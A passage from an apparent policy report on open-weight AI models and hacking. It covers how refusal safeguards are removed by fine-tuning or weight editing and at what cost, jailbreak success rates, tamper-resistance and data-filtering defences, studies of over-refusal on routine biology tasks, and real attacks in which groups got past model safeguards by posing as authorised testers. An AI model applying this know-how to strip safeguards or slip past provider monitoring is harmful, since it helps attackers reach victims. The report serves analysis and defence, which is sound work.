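The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls 66% a quarter in that early period, or nearly ninefold in six months, and 32% a quarter two years later. Open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within four to eight months, when the price of that level of ability is still dropping quickly.

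Hacking costs may fall more slowly than this. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the decline was slower on the game puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given quality of AI fell by only about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Removing benchmarks suspected of contamination considerably changed Zhu's estimate of the annual fall.

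Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. An attacker who repeats the same kind of attack can keep switching to the cheapest model that manages it, so Roodman and Bye's faster estimate fits that case better. But an attack takes many steps and some failed runs, unlike an exam question, which takes one answer, so the cost per successful attack could easily fall by less than 13-fold a year.

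Better software makes an open-weight model cheaper to run after its release. On the day the K3 weights came out, the company Inferact published a small companion model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass. In vLLM's tests on 16 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

Chip rents can also rise. In May 2026 Spheron calculated that Kimi K2.6 cost $2.17 per million tokens on eight H200 chips, which implies a spot price of about $1.76 per chip-hour. By November Spheron's spot price was $3.35. At the same speed, a million tokens would then have cost about $4.14.

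## What happens to safeguards when weights are released

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI needed no jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) to run its $42 attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Providers of closed models usually have two kinds of protection against misuse. Model-level safeguards, chiefly a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, are part of the weights. System-level safeguards, such as filters and account bans, run on the provider's servers. Only the model-level safeguards are included when someone downloads the model, and that person can remove them.

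### One request on two systems

Suppose someone asks a model to break into a hospital's network and copy its patient records. On a closed service, the request may first go through an input classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous requests. If the classifier lets it through, the main model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier can block the answer before it reaches the user.

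The provider can also look for patterns across an account's activity. Forty questions about the same hospital's login page are suspicious, even though one would prove little, and the provider can close the account. It can then use the case to improve its classifiers or retrain the model. In an emergency, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

Bans matter because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing useful help and a 20% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has about a 20% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If nobody can close the account, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. Real attackers can open new accounts, but each one takes effort and may leave a trace.

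A self-hosted model has no input or output classifiers unless the user installs them. The model may still refuse a request, but the user can reword it, repeat it indefinitely or alter the model. No provider sees the user's requests or can cut off access. The developer may later publish a corrected version, but the user can keep running the old one.

Even the refusals that remain may be easy to bypass. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

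Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. The effects of the training come with the weights, but the screening and monitoring protect only a service whose operator runs them. Hosting companies can add other filters, but an attacker running a private copy has no reason to do so. One such filter is Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

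### Why trained refusal is easy to undo

Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold an answer, and does not reliably remove the knowledge needed to write one. Some of that knowledge has to stay, because a model must be able to recognise a memory fault to repair it.

Developers also add refusals late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. Someone with the weights can train the model further so that it answers instead. This takes little work because the knowledge is already there and only the refusal behavior has to change. Editing the weights directly can have the same effect. The internal signals that lead to a refusal are fairly distinct from the model's other abilities, so an edit can weaken them without doing much damage to those abilities. Developers have to apply more thorough safeguards, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data,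 before release.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of research by Anthropic, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That would rent a server with eight B300 chips for about 22 hours at Spheron's spot price. Only one person has to pay this, because anyone can share the altered model. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards removed. People who use those versions don't need to know how to remove safeguards themselves.

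Larger models have more to reveal once the refusals are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this for hacking, biology and chemistry:

`safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with them`

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that removing safeguards raised scores on dangerous tasks more in larger models. As a hypothetical example, a small model and a large one might both score 5% with safeguards and look equally safe as released, but score 15% and 60% without them. Kimi K3 is nearly seven times as large as the largest model tested. The exact trend may not continue that far, but removing safeguards from a more capable model will generally expose more dangerous ability.

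### Why a release is permanent

When the provider of a closed model updates it on its servers, every customer's next request can go to the new version. An open-weight developer can publish a better version and delete the old one from Hugging Face, but other people still have copies of the old version, and any one of them can share it again.

Old copies of ordinary software also remain in use, but most users have a reason to install a security patch: it protects them. A patch that strengthens a model's refusals restricts the person who installs it, so the people it is meant to stop are the least likely to want it.

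Evaluators often find problems only after the weights are out. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. On 9 November, at least four days after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, researchers at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI published a simple way past the model's refusals (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Moonshot may be able to block this method on its own service, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

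K3 was an exception. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the weights came out and reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from developing exploits or attempting offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

### Tests of models as shipped

Evaluators usually test a model with its trained refusals intact. The table includes results from CAISI, AISI and the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web covered SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

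| Model | Tester | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 agentic exploit tasks | refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | offensive hacking and dual-use biology | refused none |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | short hacking tasks | refused a few at first |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | exploits and a simulated network | safeguards did not prevent attempts |
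| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | simulated networks | refused none |

CAISI's 30 requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and avoiding common defences. Each was a single message that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Its refusals therefore offer some protection against a person who makes a crude request in a chat window and gives up after a refusal.

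For the exploit tasks, CAISI counted how many of 300 possible messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, though with only ten tasks, that result is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 31%. SaferAI's evaluation of the same model and the government tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro also suggest low refusal rates.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models had the protections that ordinary customers get. This comparison shows what users of each model can do, but not how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the American models also had classifiers. GLM-5.2 might refuse more requests on Z.ai's service, which CAISI did not test.

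SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in both areas, but the unfinished benchmark is weak evidence for the hacking comparison.

### Why attack tasks avoid refusals

GLM-5.2 probably accepted CAISI's exploit tasks because they did not state a harmful purpose. A request for the strongest possible exploit against a supplied vulnerable program could come from a criminal or from a security engineer who needs to know how urgent a repair is. The model cannot verify who sent the request or whether a claim of permission is true.

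The work itself gives few further clues, because it looks much like any difficult programming job, and developers reward their models for finishing those. If they teach refusal mainly through short questions with an obvious harmful purpose, the model may never learn to stop halfway through a long task. This would explain why K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests in FAR.AI's tests but refused none of AISI's simulated attacks, though Z.ai and Moonshot have not published enough about their refusal training to confirm it.

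A stricter model would refuse to help with more attacks, but it would also refuse more legitimate security work, such as Hugging Face's analysis of its July break-in. Closed providers can reduce this problem by checking who their customers are and giving approved ones a less restricted version. A developer can't do this with public weights, because everyone gets the same file.

### Biology questions

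CAISI also asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The test measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A long but mistaken answer could therefore look more dangerous than a short, accurate one. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American services, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* separates compliance from correctness in one of its biology tests, where one model judges whether an answer is a refusal and a jury of three others judges whether it is correct.

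More refusals do not always make a model safer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models refused a significant share of routine biology tasks, and that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology. A harmless task with alarming keywords could trigger a refusal, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file could go unnoticed. Providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs tested the agent at all. Some of the American models' apparent advantage in CAISI's test may therefore come from caution that would also hinder legitimate researchers.

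### Why prompting shows only the minimum

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because it tested only misuse through prompts. If the best of 30 public jailbreaks an evaluator tries gets harmful answers to 10% of requests, an attacker who finds a better one will get more. If the attacker also has the weights and removes the refusals, the figure may approach 100%, however well the model did in CAISI's tests.

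In later tests, K3.1 Pro's compliance rose from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% when Struppek and colleagues used their bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but FAR.AI's result for a different Chinese model makes theirs easier to believe. Neither result came from altering the weights, so both are lower bounds too.

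The lower bound applies to how often a model complies. A model that complies may still fail at the task, as K3 often did on ExploitBench. Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to the model's existing skills without improving them.

### When closed safeguards fail

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to judge 360 test prompts for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Gemini classified all of them as harmful or blocked them, and Grok did so for 359. Recognising a harmful request is evidently not enough to make a model refuse it during a jailbreak attempt.

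Some closed services have safeguards that are harder to bypass. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because Anthropic was testing its own product and used only simple techniques. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 is more independent support, though SaferAI was trying to finish a benchmark rather than break the safeguards.

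The provider of a closed model still has several protections after a jailbreak. Its output classifier may catch an answer the model should not have given. Its records may show what the attacker asked for and which other accounts used the same jailbreak. It can ban those accounts, block the jailbreak for everyone, restrict a dangerous ability to approved customers or withdraw the model. These measures can't take back an exploit the attacker has already saved, and most of them depend on the provider noticing the jailbreak, so a provider that rarely checks its records loses much of this advantage.

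The objection is strongest when the closed model is far more capable than any open one. If a jailbreak on GPT-6.2 Astra went unnoticed for a day, an attacker might do things that K3.1 Pro could not, such as break into a network like Zero Energy. But that attack typically took Astra about 15 hours, which would give OpenAI some time to notice and cut off access. Moonshot could not see an attack running on someone else's copy of K3.1 Pro.

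## What developers can do before releasing weights

A developer can't change a model that other people have downloaded, so protection must be built into the weights beforehand or come from the timing of the release. Developers and researchers have tried removing dangerous material from the training data, training models to resist later changes, attacking their own models before release, and withholding the weights. These measures can delay misuse or make it harder, but their effect on hacking has so far been small.

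### What Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro

Constantin reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version with that material included and ran both on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The odds in the table are the share of tasks a model solved divided by the share it failed.

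| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The cut raised K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. It also put the model slightly behind V4.1-Flash, another open model, so Moonshot met its aim on this test.

The effect of the cut looks smaller compared with how quickly Moonshot improves its models. The cut lowered the model's ability by roughly 140 points when converted to CAISI's scale. The uncut version was about 510 points ahead of K3, which Moonshot had launched 99 days earlier. At that rate, the company would make up the loss in about four weeks.

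K3.1 Pro performed strongly on longer attacks despite the cut. AISI called it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges. The uncut version might have done even better, but there are no results for it on those ranges, so it is unclear how much the cut reduced performance there.

Moonshot also started filtering out attack material late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and the company could filter only the data for that added training. Anything K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights.

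### Filtering before training begins

Filtering training data can be more effective if developers do it before the model has learned anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than nine in ten documents contain few enough of these terms to go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it labels dangerous. It needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8%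 of the total.

On the harder of two tests of dual-use biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as safeguards added only after training.

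That still costs very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on an H200 chip and costs about $50. K3 uses 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same run would cost roughly $750, plus the cost of holding the larger model in memory.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computation. The collection of documents and test questions they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

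Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained models on protein sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text, but left out the proteins of viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size. But the missing sequences are easy to get from a public database. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on those sequences restored the lost ability and cost between $47 and $79.

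### Stronger filters

Two other studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and found ways to strengthen the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because models can learn a lot from stray passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

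Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When asked about health, the filtered model wrote statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". When they removed whole documents instead, the matching unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse it. After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one.

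Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active forgetting. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1 billion parameters, the model with active forgetting needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering.

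The advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is a promising sign for bigger models. However, one H100 chip can process 2.09 million tokens in under a minute. Every model in these studies is also at least 400 times smaller than K3, so assuming that the trend continues to that size is a long extrapolation.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

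Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions on dual-use biology. They asked each question once alone and once with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues got better results by adding circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Models with this protection resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

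O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions but less reassuring for an agent, which can read a description of a software flaw, write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again. Many people who could find the same description could not do this.

Hacking agents also tend to have access to useful documents. ExploitBench supplies the source code and the patch, and a harness can include web search. K3.1 Pro had no internet access on AISI's ranges, so a real attacker could give it information that it lacked in those tests.

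### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but doubt that it works for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Specialised virology is a good example of such precise knowledge. Hacking also draws on some precise knowledge, but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which models learn from millions of documents that developers want to keep.

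Harmless and harmful training data also overlap. If Z.ai had removed every security fix from GLM-5's training data, for example, the model would probably write less secure programs.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes this overlap in a related method, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge when the method was applied to biology, but hacking also required about 4,200 security documents, because without them the model tended to refuse harmless security questions.

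Something similar happened in the medical experiments, where Glarou and Jaggi's forgetting steps hardly affected general text but did some damage to biology, the closest subject to medicine. Making a model forget hacking could likewise damage programming, the closest subject to hacking and a large part of what customers pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding skills have many legitimate uses but could also help in an attack.

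Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to a technique that appears in none of its training documents, so filtering those documents would not remove it. The developer would have to leave out the tasks that teach the technique. Z.ai could have dropped the security tasks from GLM-5.3's training, but it could hardly have dropped debugging.

Moonshot's results fit this explanation. Rathi and Radford's filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its gain over K3 on the exploit test. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot filtered only part of the training, but the difference is large.

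Some hacking knowledge is probably specific enough to filter out of training data. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to obtain, partly because publishing them raises ethical problems. If a developer leaves such records out, an attacker may struggle to replace them. But the paper argues that defenders need agents with these skills, so effective filtering would also make the model less useful to defenders.

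### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack during training. The developer starts with a model that has ordinary safeguards, simulates an attacker fine-tuning it, and measures how dangerous the result is. Then it adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. Over many rounds, training minimises this sum:

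`λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)`

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is large when the attacked model is still dangerous, and E_attack averages L_TR over different attacks. L_retain is large when the original model has lost general ability. The two λ values set how much each term counts. Without the L_retain term, the easiest way to minimize the loss would be to destroy the model's general ability.

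The choice of L_TR matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make the first few steps of the attack go badly, but the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising the entropy of the attacked model's next-token predictions worked better. In their tests against up to 26 attacks, the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

Later tests were much less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74.

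TAR lowered the worst score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76. But it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that much damage to the model for a small gain in protection.

Some defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help when a company accidentally weakens a model's refusals through fine-tuning, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

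This gap between early claims and later results seems common in the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps or more, while outside testers break the best of them within several hundred. Their own tests covered defences that make a model refuse, so the results are not evidence against filtering, which leaves less information in the model to extract.

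### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

A developer that can't stop people from altering a model can still test what an altered copy could do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with its closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. The copy did worse than o3, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

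A test like this has to be aggressive but preserve the model's capabilities. Hossain and colleagues found that an attack aimed only at raising the harmfulness score could cut a Qwen model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The altered model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the knowledge that would make its answers dangerous.

Removing refusals would reveal little about K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks. A more useful test would give a copy extra training on attack material. Moonshot's uncut version is close to such a copy, and its result of 90.5% roughly indicates what someone might achieve by putting the missing material back. An attacker could do better with more training or a better harness, so even a careful worst-case test can underestimate the danger.

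The test probably costs little compared with training the model, but the developer must have skilled attackers on its staff and keep the worsened copy from leaking. Deciding which results should stop a release is harder. If the standard is that a model must not be much more dangerous than the open models already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro has this weakness. A score of 81% looks acceptable beside V4.1-Flash's 85.7%, but it would have looked alarming in July, when K3 scored 33.3%.

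### What eleven days can buy

A developer can also offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. The table shows how long Z.ai and Moonshot waited, and when British or American government testers reported on each model's hacking ability.

| Model | First available | Weights published | Delay | Government assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days | about three weeks after the weights |
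| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | 4 days before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | due by 4 November | about 12 days | about a month after the weights |

Only Z.ai presented its delay as a security measure. When it launched GLM-5.3, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, Axios reported. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and subscribers could use the model through Z.ai's service. Moonshot AI attributed K3's delay to technical details it was working out with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights ahead of its deadline, so the two delays were equally long.

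It is unclear what changed in GLM-5.3 during those eleven days. Z.ai's model card for the released weights gives the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores as at launch and does not describe any safety work. If Z.ai used the time to strengthen the model's refusals, anyone willing to spend about $1,200 could remove them.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a related model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, under an MIT licence while the larger model was still on hold. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, the delay gave even less protection than it seemed to.

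A short delay between opening a model's service and releasing its weights can allow time for an outside test. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of K3 a week after Moonshot opened the service, so an eleven-day delay is enough for a first look. But Moonshot had promised at launch to release the weights by 27 July, and it kept to that date despite the agencies' findings. A test during the delay can affect the release only if the developer is willing to miss its deadline.

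The eleven days between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights gave defenders little time beyond the roughly five months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. If Z.ai had reported on launch day all 2,436 vulnerabilities it says its models found, maintainers would have had to fix more than 220 a day to finish before the weights came out, and users would still have had to install the patches. A delay of several months would be much more useful.

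Delaying the release of the weights by a week or two probably costs the developer very little. The developer may even gain, because other hosts can't compete with its service until the weights are out. A longer delay costs more, because customers who want to run the model themselves may choose a rival. The delay protects the public only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

### Early access and held-back versions

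Giving defenders early access can make a short delay more valuable. Z.ai's partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws before everyone else had it, and the company offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers. By the launch, Z.ai's models had found more than 1,000 serious flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

Early access directly helps only the organisations that the developer includes. A hospital or small software company is unlikely to be included, though it benefits if a partner finds a flaw in a program it uses. Early access also brings a risk of leaks, and the more defenders a developer includes, the harder it is to be sure that none of them is an attacker.

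Z.ai's restrictions ended when it released the weights, and the company acknowledged beforehand that it would then be unable to control how people modified or used the model. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. An open-weight developer can similarly restrict access to its strongest model by keeping it on its own servers and releasing the weights of a weaker version.

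Moonshot could have done this with K3.1 Pro, since it had trained versions with and without the cut, but training a large model twice is expensive. Maiwald and colleagues describe a cheaper approach that confines the knowledge behind a dangerous ability to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public model and offer the complete one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model and letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Both ideas suit biology better than hacking, because much hacking skill is programming skill that the public version would also need.

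If a developer holds back its strongest version, an attacker has to recreate the missing ability, and the difficulty depends on what the developer has already published. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, another organisation could have tried to recreate it by further training the public weights of GLM-5.2. That would have required training tasks, computing power and staff who know how to run the training, which together would cost far more than the few hundred or few thousand dollars it takes to undo the other safeguards.

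## Recorded misuse and the response of defenders

Investigators have traced several attacks to open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek's. In the best-documented cases of 2026, they could identify the model because the attackers had left a server open to the internet, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Defenders now use AI too, to find flaws before attackers do and to investigate break-ins.

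### Attacks traced to open-weight models

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug. Ordinary malware carries its commands with it, but LameHug sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. Google, which called the malware PROMPTSTEAL, reported that Russia had used it against Ukraine, according to Arete's *Google Exposes AI-Powered Malware*.

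LameHug accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service, so Hugging Face could have seen the requests and closed the account. The attackers would have had more secrecy if they had hosted the model themselves.

By 2026 attackers were giving models much more of the work. In *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), the security company Hunt.io described an attackers' server it had found in June with 2,431 publicly readable files. The attackers had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two Taiwanese companies. DeepSeek V4-Pro worked out the attack logic and wrote scripts, while Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going.

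Claude Code is a harness that can connect to other companies' models, so this may not have been the split between two models that Hunt.io describes. If DeepSeek did all the reasoning, Anthropic may never have received the prompts. Hunt.io's findings also do not establish whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for a hosted service, which would have been much cheaper for a small operation.

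| Active | Attackers | Models | How investigators identified the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Russian, against Ukraine | Qwen | from the malware |
| May to August 2026 | four groups, working in several languages | mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | open servers |
| June 2026 | suspected Chinese group | DeepSeek V4-Pro | open server |
| October 2026 | Vapor Panda, linked to China | mainly DeepSeek | a control server that was sometimes open |

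The security company CrowdStrike investigated the four groups in the second row. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that one group broke into at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing.

These reports may overlap. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek against Asian organisations. This could be one of the groups in the table. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. Researchers can't say how much of the increase came from AI without knowing what else changed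 in that time, such as the size of the groups.

### Vapor Panda and ARTEX

The most detailed public case involves Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that the group used DeepSeek and a second commercial model, along with a harness called ARTEX, to attack several high-value targets. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that ARTEX has a main agent that directs planning and working agents, which share their findings.

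Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days from 17 October. A person stayed in charge and sent instructions in Chinese at important points. AI agents did the rest, running more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing them.

Planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one break-in. Those tokens would cost about $17 at the average price per token in AISI's $1.19 run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $1,190 at the price in its Claude Opus 4.6 runs. Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike concluded from the four other groups that the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the token budget, not the engineering. Cheap open-weight models reduce that obstacle because the same budget buys more tokens.

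It is less clear how often Vapor Panda succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, fewer than 5% of the targets. Trent mentions press comments that about 70% of targets showed confirmed or moderately certain signs of intrusion. The two figures must be based on very different standards, and the lower one is better supported. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that neither CrowdStrike nor the news report it draws on cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

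Other attackers have used ARTEX. In a 13 November alert, which the Salina Post republished in *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers had been using it since at least August. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a ConnectWise backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

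ARTEX has no model of its own and works with any language model, so its use in an attack is not evidence that the attacker chose an open-weight one. The FBI's alert is less independent than it looks, because most of its case detail came from companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub in October, but others had already copied it. The security company ReversingLabs grouped 184 samples into 11 families of copies, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. The copies can also endanger the attackers who use them, since one version, which users downloaded about 9,000 times, had a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it.

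### Why self-hosted attacks are hard to count

A closed provider can act when it finds that its model is being misused. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group linked to China was using Claude Code for large-scale break-ins. It banned the accounts, notified the authorities, warned industry partners and extended its detection systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

No provider can do this when attackers run a model on their own machines. The victim may notice the attack but usually sees only network traffic and the commands that reached its systems, which look much the same whichever model produced them.

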